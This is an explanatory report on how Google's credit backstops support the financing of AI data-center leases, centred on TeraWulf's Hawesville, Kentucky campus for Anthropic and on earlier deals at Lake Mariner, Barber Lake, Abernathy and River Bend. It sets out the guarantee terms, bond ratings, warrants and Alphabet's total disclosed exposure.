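# Google's credit backstop for TeraWulf's Anthropic data center in Hawesville, Kentucky

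## How developers borrow against a tenant's rent, and what a guarantor adds

On 4 November 2026 TeraWulf, an American data-center developer, announced that Google would back the rent that the AI company Anthropic will pay for a new campus in Hawesville, Kentucky. It also announced that day that the engineering firm Fluor would build the campus on the site of a former aluminum smelter. *TeraWulf Falls 4% Despite Google Backstop for $19 Billion Anthropic Leases* (Moadel, 2026) put the rent at about $19 billion over 20 years for three buildings totaling about 401 megawatts (MW).

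Bankers call a promise like Google's a credit backstop, which means a financially stronger company agrees to meet a tenant's lease obligations if the tenant fails to. The megawatt figures refer to critical IT load, the power available to the computers, excluding cooling and electrical losses.

### The four companies

TeraWulf started as a bitcoin miner in February 2021 and listed on Nasdaq through a merger that December. It now earns most of its revenue by building data centers with power and cooling and leasing them to companies that run AI computers. It is small for the project it has taken on. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reported in *锁定1276亿大单！谷歌出手担保，Anthropic算力提供方的巨型数据中心开建* that TeraWulf had revenue of about $45 million and a net loss of about $941 million in the second quarter of 2026, and a market value of about $5.8 billion on the day of the announcement.

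The tenant is Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. It signed for Hawesville in July 2026 and will rent directly from TeraWulf, which expects to own, develop and operate the campus, according to Data Center Frontier's *TeraWulf’s $19B Anthropic Lease Puts Its Brownfield AI Strategy to the Test*. Anthropic went public in November 2026 but had not yet earned the kind of credit rating that cautious lenders look for.

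Google, Alphabet's main business, is the guarantor at Hawesville through three credit support agreements, one for each building. It also designs AI chips called tensor processing units (TPUs), which Anthropic and other companies use.

Fluor, an American engineering and construction company, has agreed to handle the engineering, procurement and construction (EPC) of all three buildings under one contract. TeraWulf expects to hand the buildings over in stages between late 2027 and the second quarter of 2028.

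### From lease to repayment

According to Moadel, TeraWulf has estimated that developing the campus will cost $4 billion to $4.5 billion. At its second-quarter pace, the company would need more than twenty years to bring in the lower figure, even with no expenses. So it has to raise the money from others, and most of it will be debt.

Developers borrow against a tenant's rent through project finance, in which lenders expect one project's income to repay the loan and have a claim on that project but not on the whole company. A developer with land and a power supply first finds a tenant willing to sign a lease for ten or twenty years, which sets the size of the future rent payments. The developer then places the lease and the buildings in a separate company, which does the borrowing. At Hawesville that company is Raylan Data LLC, which TeraWulf (2026) named as the borrower in a March filing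 on an early loan. If the project fails, lenders can seize what Raylan Data owns, but they generally cannot seize the parent's other campuses unless the parent has signed its own guarantee.

TeraWulf had already borrowed this way twice. The Energy Mag's *Terawulf Adds $500M Bridge Loan for Kentucky AI Data Center* (2026) lists $3.2 billion of bonds at 7.75% from TeraWulf's WULF Compute unit for a campus in New York, and $1.3 billion at 7.25% from Flash Compute, a joint venture for a campus in Texas.

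The developer uses the borrowed money to build data halls, which are rooms of computers. It hands over each hall separately, and each hall's lease starts on its own commencement date, so rent falls due hall by hall. The rent then repays the lenders, under fairly strict controls. Moody's *CASE STUDY* on the WULF Compute bonds lists the usual ones. The borrower must repay principal on a schedule. Rent goes into a "lockbox", an account that pays out in a fixed order, typically with running costs and lenders ahead of the owner. A reserve account holds cash for debt payments in case the rent comes late, and the borrower's ability to take on more debt is limited.

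Developers sometimes borrow before they have a lease. Raylan Data took out its first loan in March 2026, four months before Anthropic signed. It was a $500 million, 364-day bridge loan, meant to fund the project until long-term money arrived, according to Cahill (2026), a law firm that worked on it. In April TeraWulf sold about $1 billion of new shares, partly to pay off bridge borrowing. A developer that waits for a lease before spending anything may have no power connection or building crew to offer a tenant, so someone has to put money in early, usually the shareholders or a short-term lender.

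Rough arithmetic shows why lenders find a long lease attractive. Rent of $19 billion over 20 years averages $950 million a year. If Raylan Data borrowed $4.5 billion at 7.75%, the rate on the New York bonds, interest would be about $350 million a year, leaving about $600 million for running costs and principal.

This arrangement depends on the $950 million in rent arriving. The two main risks are that the tenant stops paying and that the building opens late or never. Under the second, called construction risk, no rent is due while interest continues to accrue. Lenders therefore study the tenant's finances and the construction contract before they spend much time on the developer's accounts, which in TeraWulf's case would not reassure them.

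An empty data center still has some value to a lender because another tenant may want it. But an AI company is most likely to stop paying its rent when demand for AI computing has fallen, and a replacement tenant would then be hard to find at anything like the old rent.

### Credit ratings

Lenders first gauge a tenant's credit by the letter grades that rating agencies, chiefly S&P, Moody's and Fitch, publish for how likely a borrower is to pay in full and on time. The top grade is AAA at S&P and Fitch and Aaa at Moody's. The most important cutoff is for investment grade, which covers debt rated BBB- or higher by S&P and Fitch, or Baa3 or higher by Moody's. Anything lower is high-yield or "junk" debt, which pays more interest to make up for the higher risk. Many insurers and pension funds limit how much junk they hold, so a borrower just below the cutoff has fewer potential buyers for its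 debt as well as a higher rate. Junk grades usually run from BB down to CCC, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google-Linked TeraWulf Seeks $3 Billion Debt for Data Center* (2025).

Google's credit rating is far above the investment-grade threshold. The Russian trade site ServerNews, in *Google выступит поручителем по кредиту TeraWulf при строительстве ЦОД для Anthropic* (2026), reported that Google's senior unsecured debt is rated AA+ by S&P, one step below the top, and Aa2 by Moody's, two steps below. Faisal (2026), in *TeraWulf Plans $5 Billion Bond Sale*, reported that Google will back the rent until Anthropic earns an investment-grade rating, which means Anthropic does not have one yet.

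A project's bonds are rated separately from the tenant, the guarantor and the developer. The rating agency considers the creditworthiness of whoever owes the rent, the state of the building, the size of the debt and the safeguards in the loan contract. A strong guarantor improves only the first of these.

### Guaranteeing rent, guaranteeing debt and lending

Press reports on Hawesville have mixed up three arrangements. According to 凤凰网's fuller account of the announcement, Google's agreement takes effect if Anthropic, the tenant, misses payments or goes bankrupt. Google can then pay the rent due and take over the lease or, in some circumstances, pay an agreed sum to end its obligation. ServerNews instead described a debt guarantee, writing that Google would take responsibility for TeraWulf's debt if TeraWulf failed to pay, and its headline calls Google a guarantor of TeraWulf's loan.

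The table shows what a company in Google's position would face under each arrangement when things go wrong, assuming its promise is already in force.

| What goes wrong | It guaranteed the developer's debt | It guaranteed the tenant's rent | It lent the money itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tenant stops paying | Covers any shortfall to the lenders | Pays the rent | May lose part of its loan |
| The building never opens | Covers any shortfall to the lenders | Owes nothing, as no rent fell due | May lose part of its loan |
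| The tenant pays, but the developer still cannot meet its debts | Covers any shortfall to the lenders | Owes nothing | May lose part of its loan |

The situation in the last row can arise when debt falls due before the lease ends, which is common. The WULF Compute bonds fall due in 2030, after about five years, while the first leases at the New York campus run for ten. If the rent has not paid off the whole debt by 2030, WULF Compute must borrow again to repay the rest, at whatever rate lenders then charge. A guarantee of the rent makes that new loan easier to get, but it does not oblige the guarantor to provide the loan.

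A lender hands over cash on the first day, while a company that gives either kind of guarantee pays only if some event occurs, such as a tenant's default. Accountants call the guarantor's obligation a contingent liability.

The $19 billion is the rent that TeraWulf expects to collect over 20 years, and neither Google nor anyone else has paid it yet. The Chinese finance site 金融界 made this point in *谷歌为190亿美元AI数据中心租约提供信用支持，Anthropic算力支出激增77%* (2026), four days after the announcement. At that time, TeraWulf had not disclosed the size of the eventual loan or its interest rate.

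### An invented loan

A guarantor's value to a borrower depends on the chance of default, the loss if it happens, and the rate lenders could earn safely elsewhere. All the numbers in the following example are invented.

A project company borrows $100 million for one year against a finished building. Lenders could earn 4% on government debt. There is a 5% chance that the tenant defaults during the year, and if it does, the lenders get back $60 million by selling the building. To do as well on average as they would with government debt, they need an interest rate r such that

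0.95 × 100 × (1 + r) + 0.05 × 60 = 104

The first term is what lenders receive if the tenant pays, and the second is what they recover if it defaults, each multiplied by its probability. The resulting interest rate is about 6.3%. Of the 2.3 points above the safe rate, 2 cover the expected loss (a 5% chance of losing 40%), and the rest makes up for the interest lenders lose when the tenant defaults. Real lenders would charge more, because they dislike uncertainty and cannot know the 5% exactly.

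Now suppose a highly rated company guarantees the rent. The lenders lose money only if the tenant defaults and the guarantor fails too. Assume the guarantor has a 2% chance of failing in a year when the tenant has already failed. That is pessimistic for a company rated AA+, but a slump that ruins an AI tenant could also hurt its guarantor. The chance of a loss drops to 2% of 5%, or one in a thousand, and the rate lenders need falls to about 4.04%. The borrower saves roughly $2.3 million a year on the $100 million it borrowed.

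The guarantor now bears the risk and can expect to pay out about $2 million a year on average. If it doesn't charge in full for the guarantee, it must want something else from the deal or expect to lose less than the lenders would, for instance because it could use the building itself.

The example so far assumes a finished building. If the building still has to be built, there is also a risk that it never opens. With a 3% chance of that happening, and lenders recovering half their money if it does, they would need an interest rate of about 8.2% without a guarantor and about 5.7% with one covering the rent. Nearly all of the remaining gap above the safe rate of 4% comes from construction risk, which the guarantee doesn't cover. The example also overstates the guarantee's value by assuming that it applies from the first day. At Hawesville, Google's obligation for each building begins only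 when the lease on that building's last data hall has started, so if Anthropic failed before then, TeraWulf and its lenders would bear the loss.

Real bonds show a similar pattern. When WULF Compute sold $3.2 billion of debt in October 2025, Google was already backing rent at the New York campus, and investors placed orders for more than $10 billion. But Moody's rated the bonds Ba2 and Fitch rated them BB, according to Bloomberg Law's *‘Google Backstop’ Adds New Twist to Data Center Financing Frenzy* (2025). Both grades are two steps below investment grade, and Moody's grade is nine steps below the one ServerNews reported for Google itself. Much of the campus was still under construction, and Google's support took effect only as buildings opened. For example, $600 million of the support took effect on delivery of the building known as CB3, which TeraWulf (2026) dated to early July 2026, almost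 nine months after the bond sale.

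## August to October 2025: Google's first backstop, at TeraWulf's Lake Mariner campus in New York

Google first backed a tenant's rent in August 2025. The tenant was Fluidstack, an AI cloud company that builds and runs clusters of AI chips for other firms, which had agreed to rent two buildings, CB3 and CB4, at TeraWulf's Lake Mariner campus in western New York. The ten-year leases covered more than 200 MW. TeraWulf's *Form 8-K* (2025), filed with the US securities regulator on 14 August, put the rent at about $3.7 billion and Google's backstop at $1.8 billion.

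Fluidstack was a young company to be signing for that much. Its founders, including an Oxford student and a former Formula 1 engineer, had started it in 2017. The Fluidstack customers that TeraWulf listed for investors were AI start-ups such as Character.AI and Black Forest Labs. Fluidstack rents buildings from a developer and runs them for AI companies. At Hawesville, Anthropic rents directly, without a middleman.

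Four days after the filing, Fluidstack took up an option on a third building, CB5, with another 160 MW. TeraWulf (2025) announced that Google would add $1.4 billion to its backstop, bringing it to $3.2 billion. According to *Fluidstack Announces Three Data Center Lease Agreements* (2025), a notice from Fluidstack's law firm, Cooley, the three leases came to about $6.7 billion over their first ten years, or $16 billion if Fluidstack extends them all. Google's backstop equaled a little under half of the ten-year rent.

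### What happens if Fluidstack stops paying

Google made its promise through recognition agreements, in which a landlord agrees in advance to accept another company in the tenant's place. Akela Data, the TeraWulf subsidiary that acts as landlord, signed one with Fluidstack and Google for each building. The agreement attached to TeraWulf's filing gives Google less choice after a default than TeraWulf describes in the filing's summary. According to the summary, Google can freely choose either to pay a termination fee or to pay the overdue rent and take over the lease.

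If Fluidstack misses a payment, Akela must first notify Google, which has 15 days to say that it will pay. Google has no duty to pay at this stage, but if it pays, the lease continues as before. If nobody pays, or if Fluidstack becomes insolvent, Akela sends Google a formal default notice. Google then has 30 days to check the facts and choose what to do.

If Fluidstack defaults during the first six years of a lease, Google normally has to take over as tenant, paying the overdue rent and all later rent as it falls due. It can pay the termination fee instead only if the default comes after the sixth year, or if the equipment in the building could draw less than half of the agreed power. The second exception means that Google doesn't have to rent space that Fluidstack never filled. If Google doesn't answer within the 30 days, the contract treats it as having chosen the fee, or the takeover if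 that was its only option.

Google can also put off the decision if Fluidstack has missed payments but is not insolvent. Google then covers the rent Fluidstack doesn't pay, while Akela pursues Fluidstack for the money, in court if necessary, and passes on anything it recovers.

CB3's lease began in July 2026. If Fluidstack filled the building and then stopped paying in 2029, Google would have to pay the rent, either as the new tenant or while it put off the decision. If it stopped paying in 2033, Google could pay the fee and leave.

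Google's maximum termination fee depends on the date the lease ends. The contract sets the limits in a schedule that TeraWulf left out of the public filing. The $1.8 billion announced for the first two buildings is probably the highest figure in that schedule. The limit probably falls over time, since the debt should shrink as the project repays it. Google would pay the fee into an account that it agrees on with Akela and the lenders.

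BitcoinMiningStock's *TeraWulf, Inc. Q2 FY2025 Earnings Call* (2025) describes the backstop as providing about six years of lease protection. This fits the six-year rule. The $1.8 billion would also replace roughly six years of the $315 million a year that TeraWulf expected to earn from CB3 and CB4 after running costs.

If Google paid a termination fee, it would receive in return a share of Akela equal to the fee divided by the full cost of developing the leased premises, including financing. In a hypothetical case, a $900 million fee on a project that cost $1.5 billion would give Google 60% of Akela.

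The $1.8 billion may not limit what Google pays if it takes over the leases. Rent on the two buildings averages about $370 million a year, so a default after one year would leave Google with leases that have about $3.3 billion of rent still due. The takeover contract lets Google end a lease early, but TeraWulf left the terms for doing so out of the filing as well, so outsiders can't calculate Google's largest possible loss.

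The agreement has some gaps from a lender's point of view. If Fluidstack breaks the lease in some way other than failing to pay or becoming insolvent, Google may take over but doesn't have to. Google can also cancel the agreement on ten business days' notice if a false assurance Akela gave in it seriously harms Google and Akela doesn't fix the problem within that time.

When a lease ends, Google has up to 120 days to remove any computers it owns there. If Google takes over a lease, it must offer any Fluidstack customer that needs at least 200 MW up to a year's further use of the space. Since the first two leases came to only a little more than 200 MW, the parties apparently expected one customer to fill most of both buildings. The agreement doesn't name that customer, but TeraWulf's chief executive, Paul Prager, said on the company's August 2026 earnings call that the Kentucky lease "expands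 our relationship with Anthropic", so Anthropic was probably already using a TeraWulf campus through Fluidstack.

### The gap before the backstop starts

Google's obligation for each building begins on its lease's commencement date. Fluidstack owes no rent before then, so a rent guarantee would have nothing to cover. This timing also leaves construction risk with TeraWulf and its lenders. TeraWulf can do more than Google about delays, but the lenders can do little.

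The lenders still had to put their money in during construction. TeraWulf and Google offered them some protection for that period through the warrants Google received as payment for the backstop. The first set gave Google the right to buy 41,011,803 TeraWulf shares at one cent each, or about 8% of the company for roughly $410,000. The CB5 deal added warrants on 32.5 million more shares, raising Google's potential stake to about 14%.

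Google agreed to pledge the first set of warrants to the construction lenders until the backstop took effect, so the lenders would have a claim on them if the project failed before it opened. This protection is limited because TeraWulf's share price would probably fall sharply if its main project failed, and the warrants would lose value too.

Google can use its warrants from the commencement date or from a final completion deadline, whichever comes first, until August 2030. A late building therefore doesn't cost Google its shares, provided the lenders haven't claimed them. The contract also protects Google if TeraWulf issues shares to holders of its convertible notes, which are bonds that investors can exchange for stock. It multiplies Google's entitlement by

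(439,517,040 + n) / 439,517,040

where n is the number of new shares. If holders received 44 million shares, Google's entitlement would grow by about 10%.

Warrants have also made TeraWulf's profits hard to interpret, because its results include non-cash changes in their value. Net income for the third quarter of 2026 included a paper gain on warrants of about $728 million, according to EconoTimes' *TeraWulf Revenue Climbs 50.7% as HPC Leasing Reaches 83% of Sales* (2026). The gain was more than nine times the quarter's revenue.

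### The October 2025 bond sale

In late September 2025 Patrick Fleury, TeraWulf's finance chief, told Bloomberg Law that the company expected to raise about $3 billion through Morgan Stanley, as either a bond or a loan. The rating agencies had not yet decided how far below investment grade to rate it. Octus, a credit research and news service, cited a high-yield investor who expected ratings of Ba2 and BB and therefore an interest rate of around 6%.

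The investor was right about the ratings but underestimated the interest rate. In mid-October TeraWulf's WULF Compute unit sold $3.2 billion of bonds at 7.75%. On that much debt, the difference between 6% and 7.75% is $56 million a year in interest. The Energy Mag's *TeraWulf Prices Record $3.2B Bond Deal at 7.75%* (2025) called the sale the largest debt financing by a bitcoin miner for AI expansion.

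Interest on the bonds comes to $248 million a year. TeraWulf's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $50.6 million, according to BitcoinMiningStock's *TeraWulf, Inc. Q3 FY2025 Earnings Call* (2025), or about $200 million a year at that pace. The company was borrowing against unfinished buildings, and its existing business could not have paid even the interest.

The recognition agreements that Google signed cover only Fluidstack's lease, not the bonds. It was easy to think that Google had guaranteed the bonds, because the bonds and the backstop were both $3.2 billion. Cahill (2025), the law firm for the banks that first bought the bonds, wrote that Google's parent, Alphabet, had backstopped them, but Alphabet did not sign the agreements.

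None of the three leases had begun on the day of the bond sale, so no part of the backstop was in force. This was probably the main reason the bonds were rated junk.

The bonds also fall due in 2030, well before the leases end, so WULF Compute might have to refinance them. According to *What TeraWulf (WULF) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (Griffin, 2026), TeraWulf expects its leases to bring in about $700 million a year once CB5 is running, which should be by the end of March 2027. TeraWulf expected to keep about 85% of the rent from CB3 and CB4 after running costs. If that margin holds across the campus, about $595 million a year would be left after running costs, or roughly $350 million after interest.

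At that rate, WULF Compute would pay off about $1.2 billion in three and a half years, so it would still owe close to $2 billion in 2030 even if all its spare cash went to the bondholders. By then, Google's duty to take over the CB3 lease after a default would have only about two years left.

These risks help explain the junk rating but don't fully explain the interest rate. The investor who expected about 6% had assumed the same ratings the bonds received, so buyers wanted extra interest for something the ratings did not capture. The sale was very large, the borrower's parent had until recently earned most of its money from bitcoin, and nobody had tested a Google backstop in a default. Any of these could have raised the rate, though the evidence doesn't show how much each mattered.

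Buyers seem to have found 7.75% generous. Orders came to more than three times the amount on sale, and Bloomberg Law described investors as eager to buy. Investors often ask for more of a popular bond than they expect to receive, so the total overstates real demand. Still, TeraWulf may have been able to borrow at a lower rate. It had shown that a company with little revenue could raise $3.2 billion against unfinished buildings, provided Google agreed to back the tenant later.

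### Lake Mariner in November 2026

The campus is now partly open. The table compares TeraWulf's plans from August 2025 with the status it reported in early November 2026. The amount for CB4 is the first $1.8 billion minus the $600 million that TeraWulf (2026) reported for CB3.

| Building | Google's backstop | Plan in August 2025 | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CB3 | $600 million | Open in the first half of 2026 | Lease began on 13 July 2026 |
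| CB4 | About $1.2 billion | Open by the end of 2026 | Two of four halls have power; TeraWulf expects all 168 MW by year-end |
| CB5 | $1.4 billion | Start operating in the second half of 2026 | TeraWulf expects all 168 MW by the end of March 2027 |

CB3 opened about two weeks after its original window. CB4 can still meet its date, although rent had not started there by the November call. Fluidstack had installed and powered up equipment in the first two halls, and TeraWulf expected rent to begin soon. CB5 has slipped from the second half of 2026 to early 2027.

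TeraWulf presents the new dates as suiting its customer. In the summer of 2026, it and Fluidstack amended some of the leases to add capacity, set new delivery dates for each hall and raise the rent to pay for changes Fluidstack had requested. Fluidstack may therefore have caused at least part of the delay, though the only account of it comes from TeraWulf. The amendments did not release Google, because the recognition agreements keep its obligations in force when the landlord and tenant change the lease.

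The campus was earning rent on 102 MW in the third quarter of 2026, including older buildings outside the Fluidstack deal. TeraWulf's data-center lease income almost doubled from the previous quarter to $63 million, according to Griffin. Interest on the bonds is about $62 million a quarter, so the rent roughly covered it but left almost nothing for running costs or principal. The project needs CB4 and CB5 to open before it can support its debt comfortably.

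TeraWulf put construction costs at about $8.9 million per megawatt, within the original forecast of $8 million to $10 million. It had spent about $2.9 billion by the end of September 2026 and had about $1 billion left to spend. The bonds therefore equal roughly four-fifths of the expected construction cost. New York has issued an executive order on data centers, but TeraWulf does not expect it to delay the campus, according to The Block's *TeraWulf’s HPC leasing revenue jumps 52%, widening lead over bitcoin mining* (2026).

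At the time of the November call, more than a year after investors lent the $3.2 billion, only CB3's share of the backstop was in force. That was less than a fifth of the support that had drawn them to the deal. The other $2.6 billion depended on CB4 and CB5.

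## September 2025 to 2026: the backstop spreads to other developers

Google backed a second developer before TeraWulf had sold any bonds that relied on the first backstop. On 25 September 2025 Cipher Mining, another bitcoin miner, announced that Fluidstack would lease space at its Barber Lake site in Colorado City, Texas, for ten years. *Google backs $3 billion deal with Bitcoin miner* (Weiss, 2025) put the rent at about $3 billion, or $7 billion if Fluidstack takes up two five-year extensions. Google agreed to backstop $1.4 billion of the rent.

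The terms were close to those at Lake Mariner. Google again backed a little under half of the ten-year rent in exchange for warrants. The warrants covered about 24 million Cipher shares, or roughly 5.4% of the company, according to the law firm Davis Polk's notice of the deal, *Cipher Mining 168 MW, 10-year AI hosting agreement with Fluidstack*. That was about 3.9% of the company for each $1 billion of support, compared with about 4.4% at TeraWulf. Unlike TeraWulf's warrants, Cipher's can be settled in cash instead of shares under certain circumstances.

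Fluidstack's lawyers at Cooley said the site would house graphics processing units (GPUs), the kind of AI chip that Nvidia sells, and expected it to start operating in the second half of 2026. Their notice, *Fluidstack Announces $3 Billion in Contracted Revenue* (2025), does not name Fluidstack's customer. ServerNews has since linked both Cipher and TeraWulf to Anthropic's purchase of a million TPUs from Broadcom, which helps Google design the chips. ServerNews reported that the two miners provide the data centers, while Fluidstack sets up and maintains the equipment. Anthropic is therefore very likely the company using the space at Barber Lake, as it probably is at Lake Mariner.

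### Abernathy: a tenant that partly owned its landlord

In October 2025 TeraWulf and Fluidstack formed a joint venture to build 168 MW at Abernathy, Texas. Fluidstack made a 25-year commitment to the site that the venture expected to bring in $9.5 billion, and Google agreed to backstop $1.3 billion of Fluidstack's lease obligations, according to Paul, Weiss' *TeraWulf Expands Data Center Partnership with Fluidstack*.

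Fluidstack was now both the tenant and a part owner of the landlord. If it failed, the venture would lose both its rent and one of its two backers, so lenders needed an outside guarantor more than they had at Lake Mariner. TeraWulf has since left the venture.

Google's backstop equals only about 14% of the total rent, or less than three and a half years of average rent. It matches the $1.3 billion of 7.25% bonds sold by Flash Compute, the venture's borrowing company, just as the backstop at Lake Mariner matched WULF Compute's bonds. In both cases, the parties seem to have based the backstop's size on how much the project would borrow. If the largest termination payment at Abernathy equals the announced backstop, that payment alone could repay all the bonds' principal.

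Flash Compute owes about $94 million a year in interest, and rent at Abernathy should average $380 million a year. The rent would cover the interest about four times, compared with 2.7 times at Lake Mariner once all three buildings there are open. The longer lease also gives the venture more time to repay or refinance. Either could help explain why investors accepted an interest rate half a percentage point lower than WULF Compute's, although they also had an earlier deal to judge by.

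Google's support almost certainly ends before the Abernathy lease does. Alphabet (2026) stated in its second-quarter report that its data-center backstops had at most 15 years left. Lenders to a 25-year project would have to rely on Fluidstack alone for the last decade, or make sure the borrower repaid them before the backstop ended.

### Hut 8: a guarantee of the whole lease

On 17 December 2025, Hut 8, a third bitcoin miner, disclosed a 15-year lease with Fluidstack for 245 MW at its River Bend campus in Louisiana. The lease was worth $7 billion, and JP Morgan and Goldman Sachs were arranging the project's financing, according to CryptoSlate's *Google is secretly bankrolling a $5 billion Bitcoin pivot*.

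Google committed to much more here than it had elsewhere. Fitch found that Google would bear the payments for the full 15 years if Fluidstack defaulted, according to Wallstreetcn's *Google's Off-Balance Sheet Guarantees Surge Sixfold in Nine Months to $43.8 Billion* (2026), which draws on reporting by The Information, a technology news site. Hut 8's chief executive, Asher Genoot, said on a conference call that the contract includes another $2 billion for costs such as electricity, property tax and insurance. If Google's guarantee covers those as well, it could owe up to about $9 billion.

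Genoot also said Hut 8 gave Google no warrants. Google's return on the deal must come from something else, such as a fee or sales of its chips.

Fitch noted that, also unusually, neither side at River Bend can end its obligations because of a long construction delay. Many leases let a tenant end the lease if the building is very late. Lenders dislike that right because a delay can then make them lose the lease, and with it the guarantee, as well as some months of rent. River Bend's lenders don't face that risk, though the other construction risks remain.

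For a lender, these terms are fairly close to having Google as the tenant. Anubhav Arora, a credit analyst at Fitch, said the agency "relies heavily on the guarantees provided by Google" when it gives such projects investment-grade ratings. Some Google-backed debt had therefore reached investment grade, which the Lake Mariner bonds missed by two steps. It is unclear which projects Arora meant, but River Bend is an obvious candidate.

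People familiar with the Hut 8 deal told The Information that it was an exception and that Google was unlikely to repeat it. That claim is a little hard to accept given the totals Google later disclosed, which appear below.

### 2026: Anthropic looks for its own leases

Fluidstack was the tenant in all four of the 2025 arrangements, including Lake Mariner. In June 2026 The Information reported that Anthropic wanted to lease and run data centers itself. Anthropic had signed more than a dozen preliminary agreements in the United States, totaling over 1 gigawatt, and had discussed getting financial support from Google, according to Austin Globe's *Anthropic explores data center leases, report says*. Preliminary agreements often fall through, so Anthropic will probably sign fewer leases than that.

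A developer that leases directly to Anthropic has a much larger tenant than Fluidstack, and its rent depends only on Anthropic's finances. When Fluidstack is the tenant, the developer can lose its rent if Fluidstack gets into trouble, even if Anthropic is healthy and still needs the computers.

The change matters less to Google. According to Wallstreetcn, when Alphabet's executives assessed these guarantees, they already considered the chance that the end user, not just Fluidstack, would default. They were therefore judging Anthropic's credit before it signed a lease with any of these developers.

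The largest reported deal of this kind involves Nexus Data Centers, a private developer in Texas. At the end of July 2026, MediaPost's *Google To Guarantee Billions For Anthropic's Lease Of Data Centers* (2026) relayed reports that banks led by Morgan Stanley would lend Nexus $15 billion, with Google guaranteeing Anthropic's lease payments. The loan was not yet final, and 观点新媒体's *Anthropic数据中心拟获150亿美元银团贷款 谷歌提供有限担保* (2026) described the developer as still in detailed talks. Its headline calls Google's guarantee "limited". The loan would pay for a campus and a power plant, and Google would also supply chips.

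A $15 billion loan would be nearly five times the size of the Lake Mariner bond sale, but part of it would pay for generating electricity, so it isn't a fair guide to what lenders will advance against a data center alone. It is also unclear how much of the rent Google would cover.

TeraWulf's Hawesville campus follows the same pattern. Google has also promised support for a very different kind of company, Crux AI, a computing venture with the investment firm Blackstone in which Google holds a minority stake. Google's commitments at the end of September 2026 included $10.0 billion of future backstops for Crux, according to *Alphabet's data center backstops nearly triple to $48B* (Sean, 2026).

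Crux is also a Google customer. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3, slower than 11% over nine months*, found a $16.8 billion contract with Crux in Alphabet's revenue backlog. The backlog is business that customers have signed for but Alphabet has not yet earned. If Crux ran short of money, Google could lose some of that revenue and some of its investment, and also have to pay Crux's data-center bills.

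### The terms side by side

The table includes Lake Mariner as a starting point. The last two rows are commitments that Google was still negotiating or had not yet signed at the dates given.

| Date | Developer | Site | Tenant | End user | Critical IT load | Lease | Sum backed | What Google received | Interest on the debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2025 | TeraWulf | Lake Mariner, New York | Fluidstack | Probably Anthropic | More than 360 MW | 10 years | $3.2 billion | Warrants for about 14% | 7.75% |
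| Sept 2025 | Cipher Mining | Barber Lake, Texas | Fluidstack | Probably Anthropic | 168 MW | 10 years | $1.4 billion | Warrants for about 5.4% | |
| Oct 2025 | TeraWulf and Fluidstack | Abernathy, Texas | Fluidstack | | 168 MW | 25 years | $1.3 billion | | 7.25% |
| Dec 2025 | Hut 8 | River Bend, Louisiana | Fluidstack | | 245 MW | 15 years | Whole lease, at least $7 billion | No warrants | |
| July 2026 (in talks) | Nexus Data Centers | Texas | Anthropic | Anthropic | | | | | |
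| Sept 2026 (promised) | | | Crux AI | | | | $10.0 billion | | |

Leases got longer after the first two deals, and the 20-year lease at Hawesville continues that trend. A longer lease makes refinancing easier than it will be at Lake Mariner, because a borrower that is still owed fifteen or twenty years of rent when its bonds mature has more to offer new lenders.

Average rent also looks higher on the longer leases. It is about $1.8 million per megawatt a year at Barber Lake, $1.9 million at River Bend, $2.3 million at Abernathy and $2.4 million at Hawesville. Rent on long leases often rises every year, and the later years pull up the average, so the higher figures don't necessarily mean that space has become more expensive.

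Google's compensation for its guarantees shows no clear trend. It received warrants for shares in its first two partners but none from Hut 8, even though the Hut 8 guarantee was the largest and hardest to exit. The warrants make more sense as a fee that grows if the developer does well than as a hedge against Google's risk, which is how Wallstreetcn described them. They are a poor hedge because shares in a company that leases data centers to AI firms are likely to be worth least when its tenants are failing.

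### Google's total exposure

Alphabet discloses its backstops as a single total and does not name the developers or tenants. The table shows how that total has grown, along with two related commitments. The September 2025 figure comes from *Google now guarantees $44bn of other people's rent* (Dina, 2026), and the later figures come from Alphabet's quarterly reports and press coverage of them.

| Alphabet's commitments | 30 Sept 2025 | 31 Dec 2025 | 30 June 2026 | 30 Sept 2026 |
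|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed data-center backstops | $6.5 billion | $16.9 billion | $43.8 billion | $48.0 billion |
| Further backstops promised | | | $24.1 billion | $27.7 billion |
| Guarantees mainly for power equipment | | | $7.6 billion | $22.8 billion |

The three September 2026 figures add up to $98.5 billion. Only the first is what Google could already owe under signed data-center backstops. The second depends on contracts that the parties have not completed. The third is mostly to help suppliers order equipment for Google's own future electricity purchases, so it has little to do with other companies' rent.

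Most of the growth in signed backstops came in the first half of 2026. The third quarter added only $4.2 billion, while guarantees for power equipment tripled. Google signed the Hawesville agreements in November, so they are not part of the $48.0 billion, though Alphabet may have counted them among its promised backstops.

The deals that developers announced in 2025 account for about $13 billion of the $16.9 billion in signed backstops at the end of that year. Lake Mariner, Barber Lake and Abernathy come to $5.9 billion, and River Bend adds at least $7 billion. Signed backstops rose by another $31.1 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and much of that increase is hard to match to a named project. Nexus may account for some of it if the talks ended in a deal.

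Google has probably agreed to cover a larger share of the rent in many of its recent deals than it did in its first three, even if it never repeated the Hut 8 terms exactly. In August 2026 Wallstreetcn reported that the guarantees covered about ten projects and 2.4 gigawatts. Dividing the June total by that capacity gives roughly $18 million per megawatt, compared with an average of about $8.5 million for Lake Mariner, Barber Lake and Abernathy, and about $29 million for River Bend.

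Part of the gap could come from how Alphabet calculates its total. The September 2025 figure was already about 40% higher than the two backstops announced by then, which suggests either an unannounced deal or a broader measure of what Google might owe.

#### What Google expects to lose

Alphabet treats the backstops as credit derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on whether someone else defaults. The notional amount it reported for June 2026, $43.8 billion, is the most Google might have to pay in the default scenarios the contracts cover. The fair value, a liability of $815 million that month, is an estimate of what the obligation would cost at that time, given the chance of default and what Google could recover.

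The fair value was therefore about 1.9% of the notional amount. Suppose Google expected to lose a fifth of the guaranteed sum whenever a tenant defaulted, and could recover the rest by using the building or renting it out. Ignoring interest, a 1.9% expected loss would then imply about a 9% chance of default over the life of the guarantees. That seems optimistic for young companies without strong credit ratings, unless Google expects to recover more than four-fifths.

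Alphabet has to rely partly on its own assumptions to estimate the liability, because nobody trades these contracts and no tenant has defaulted yet. The estimate was lower at the end of 2025, at $69 million, or 0.4% of the notional amount. Since then, Google may have backed riskier tenants or longer terms, or it may have become more cautious about its earlier backstops.

The liability grew by $746 million in six months, but Alphabet recorded only $77 million of losses on credit derivatives over the same period. It probably booked most of the rest of the increase against what it received, such as warrants, for new guarantees.

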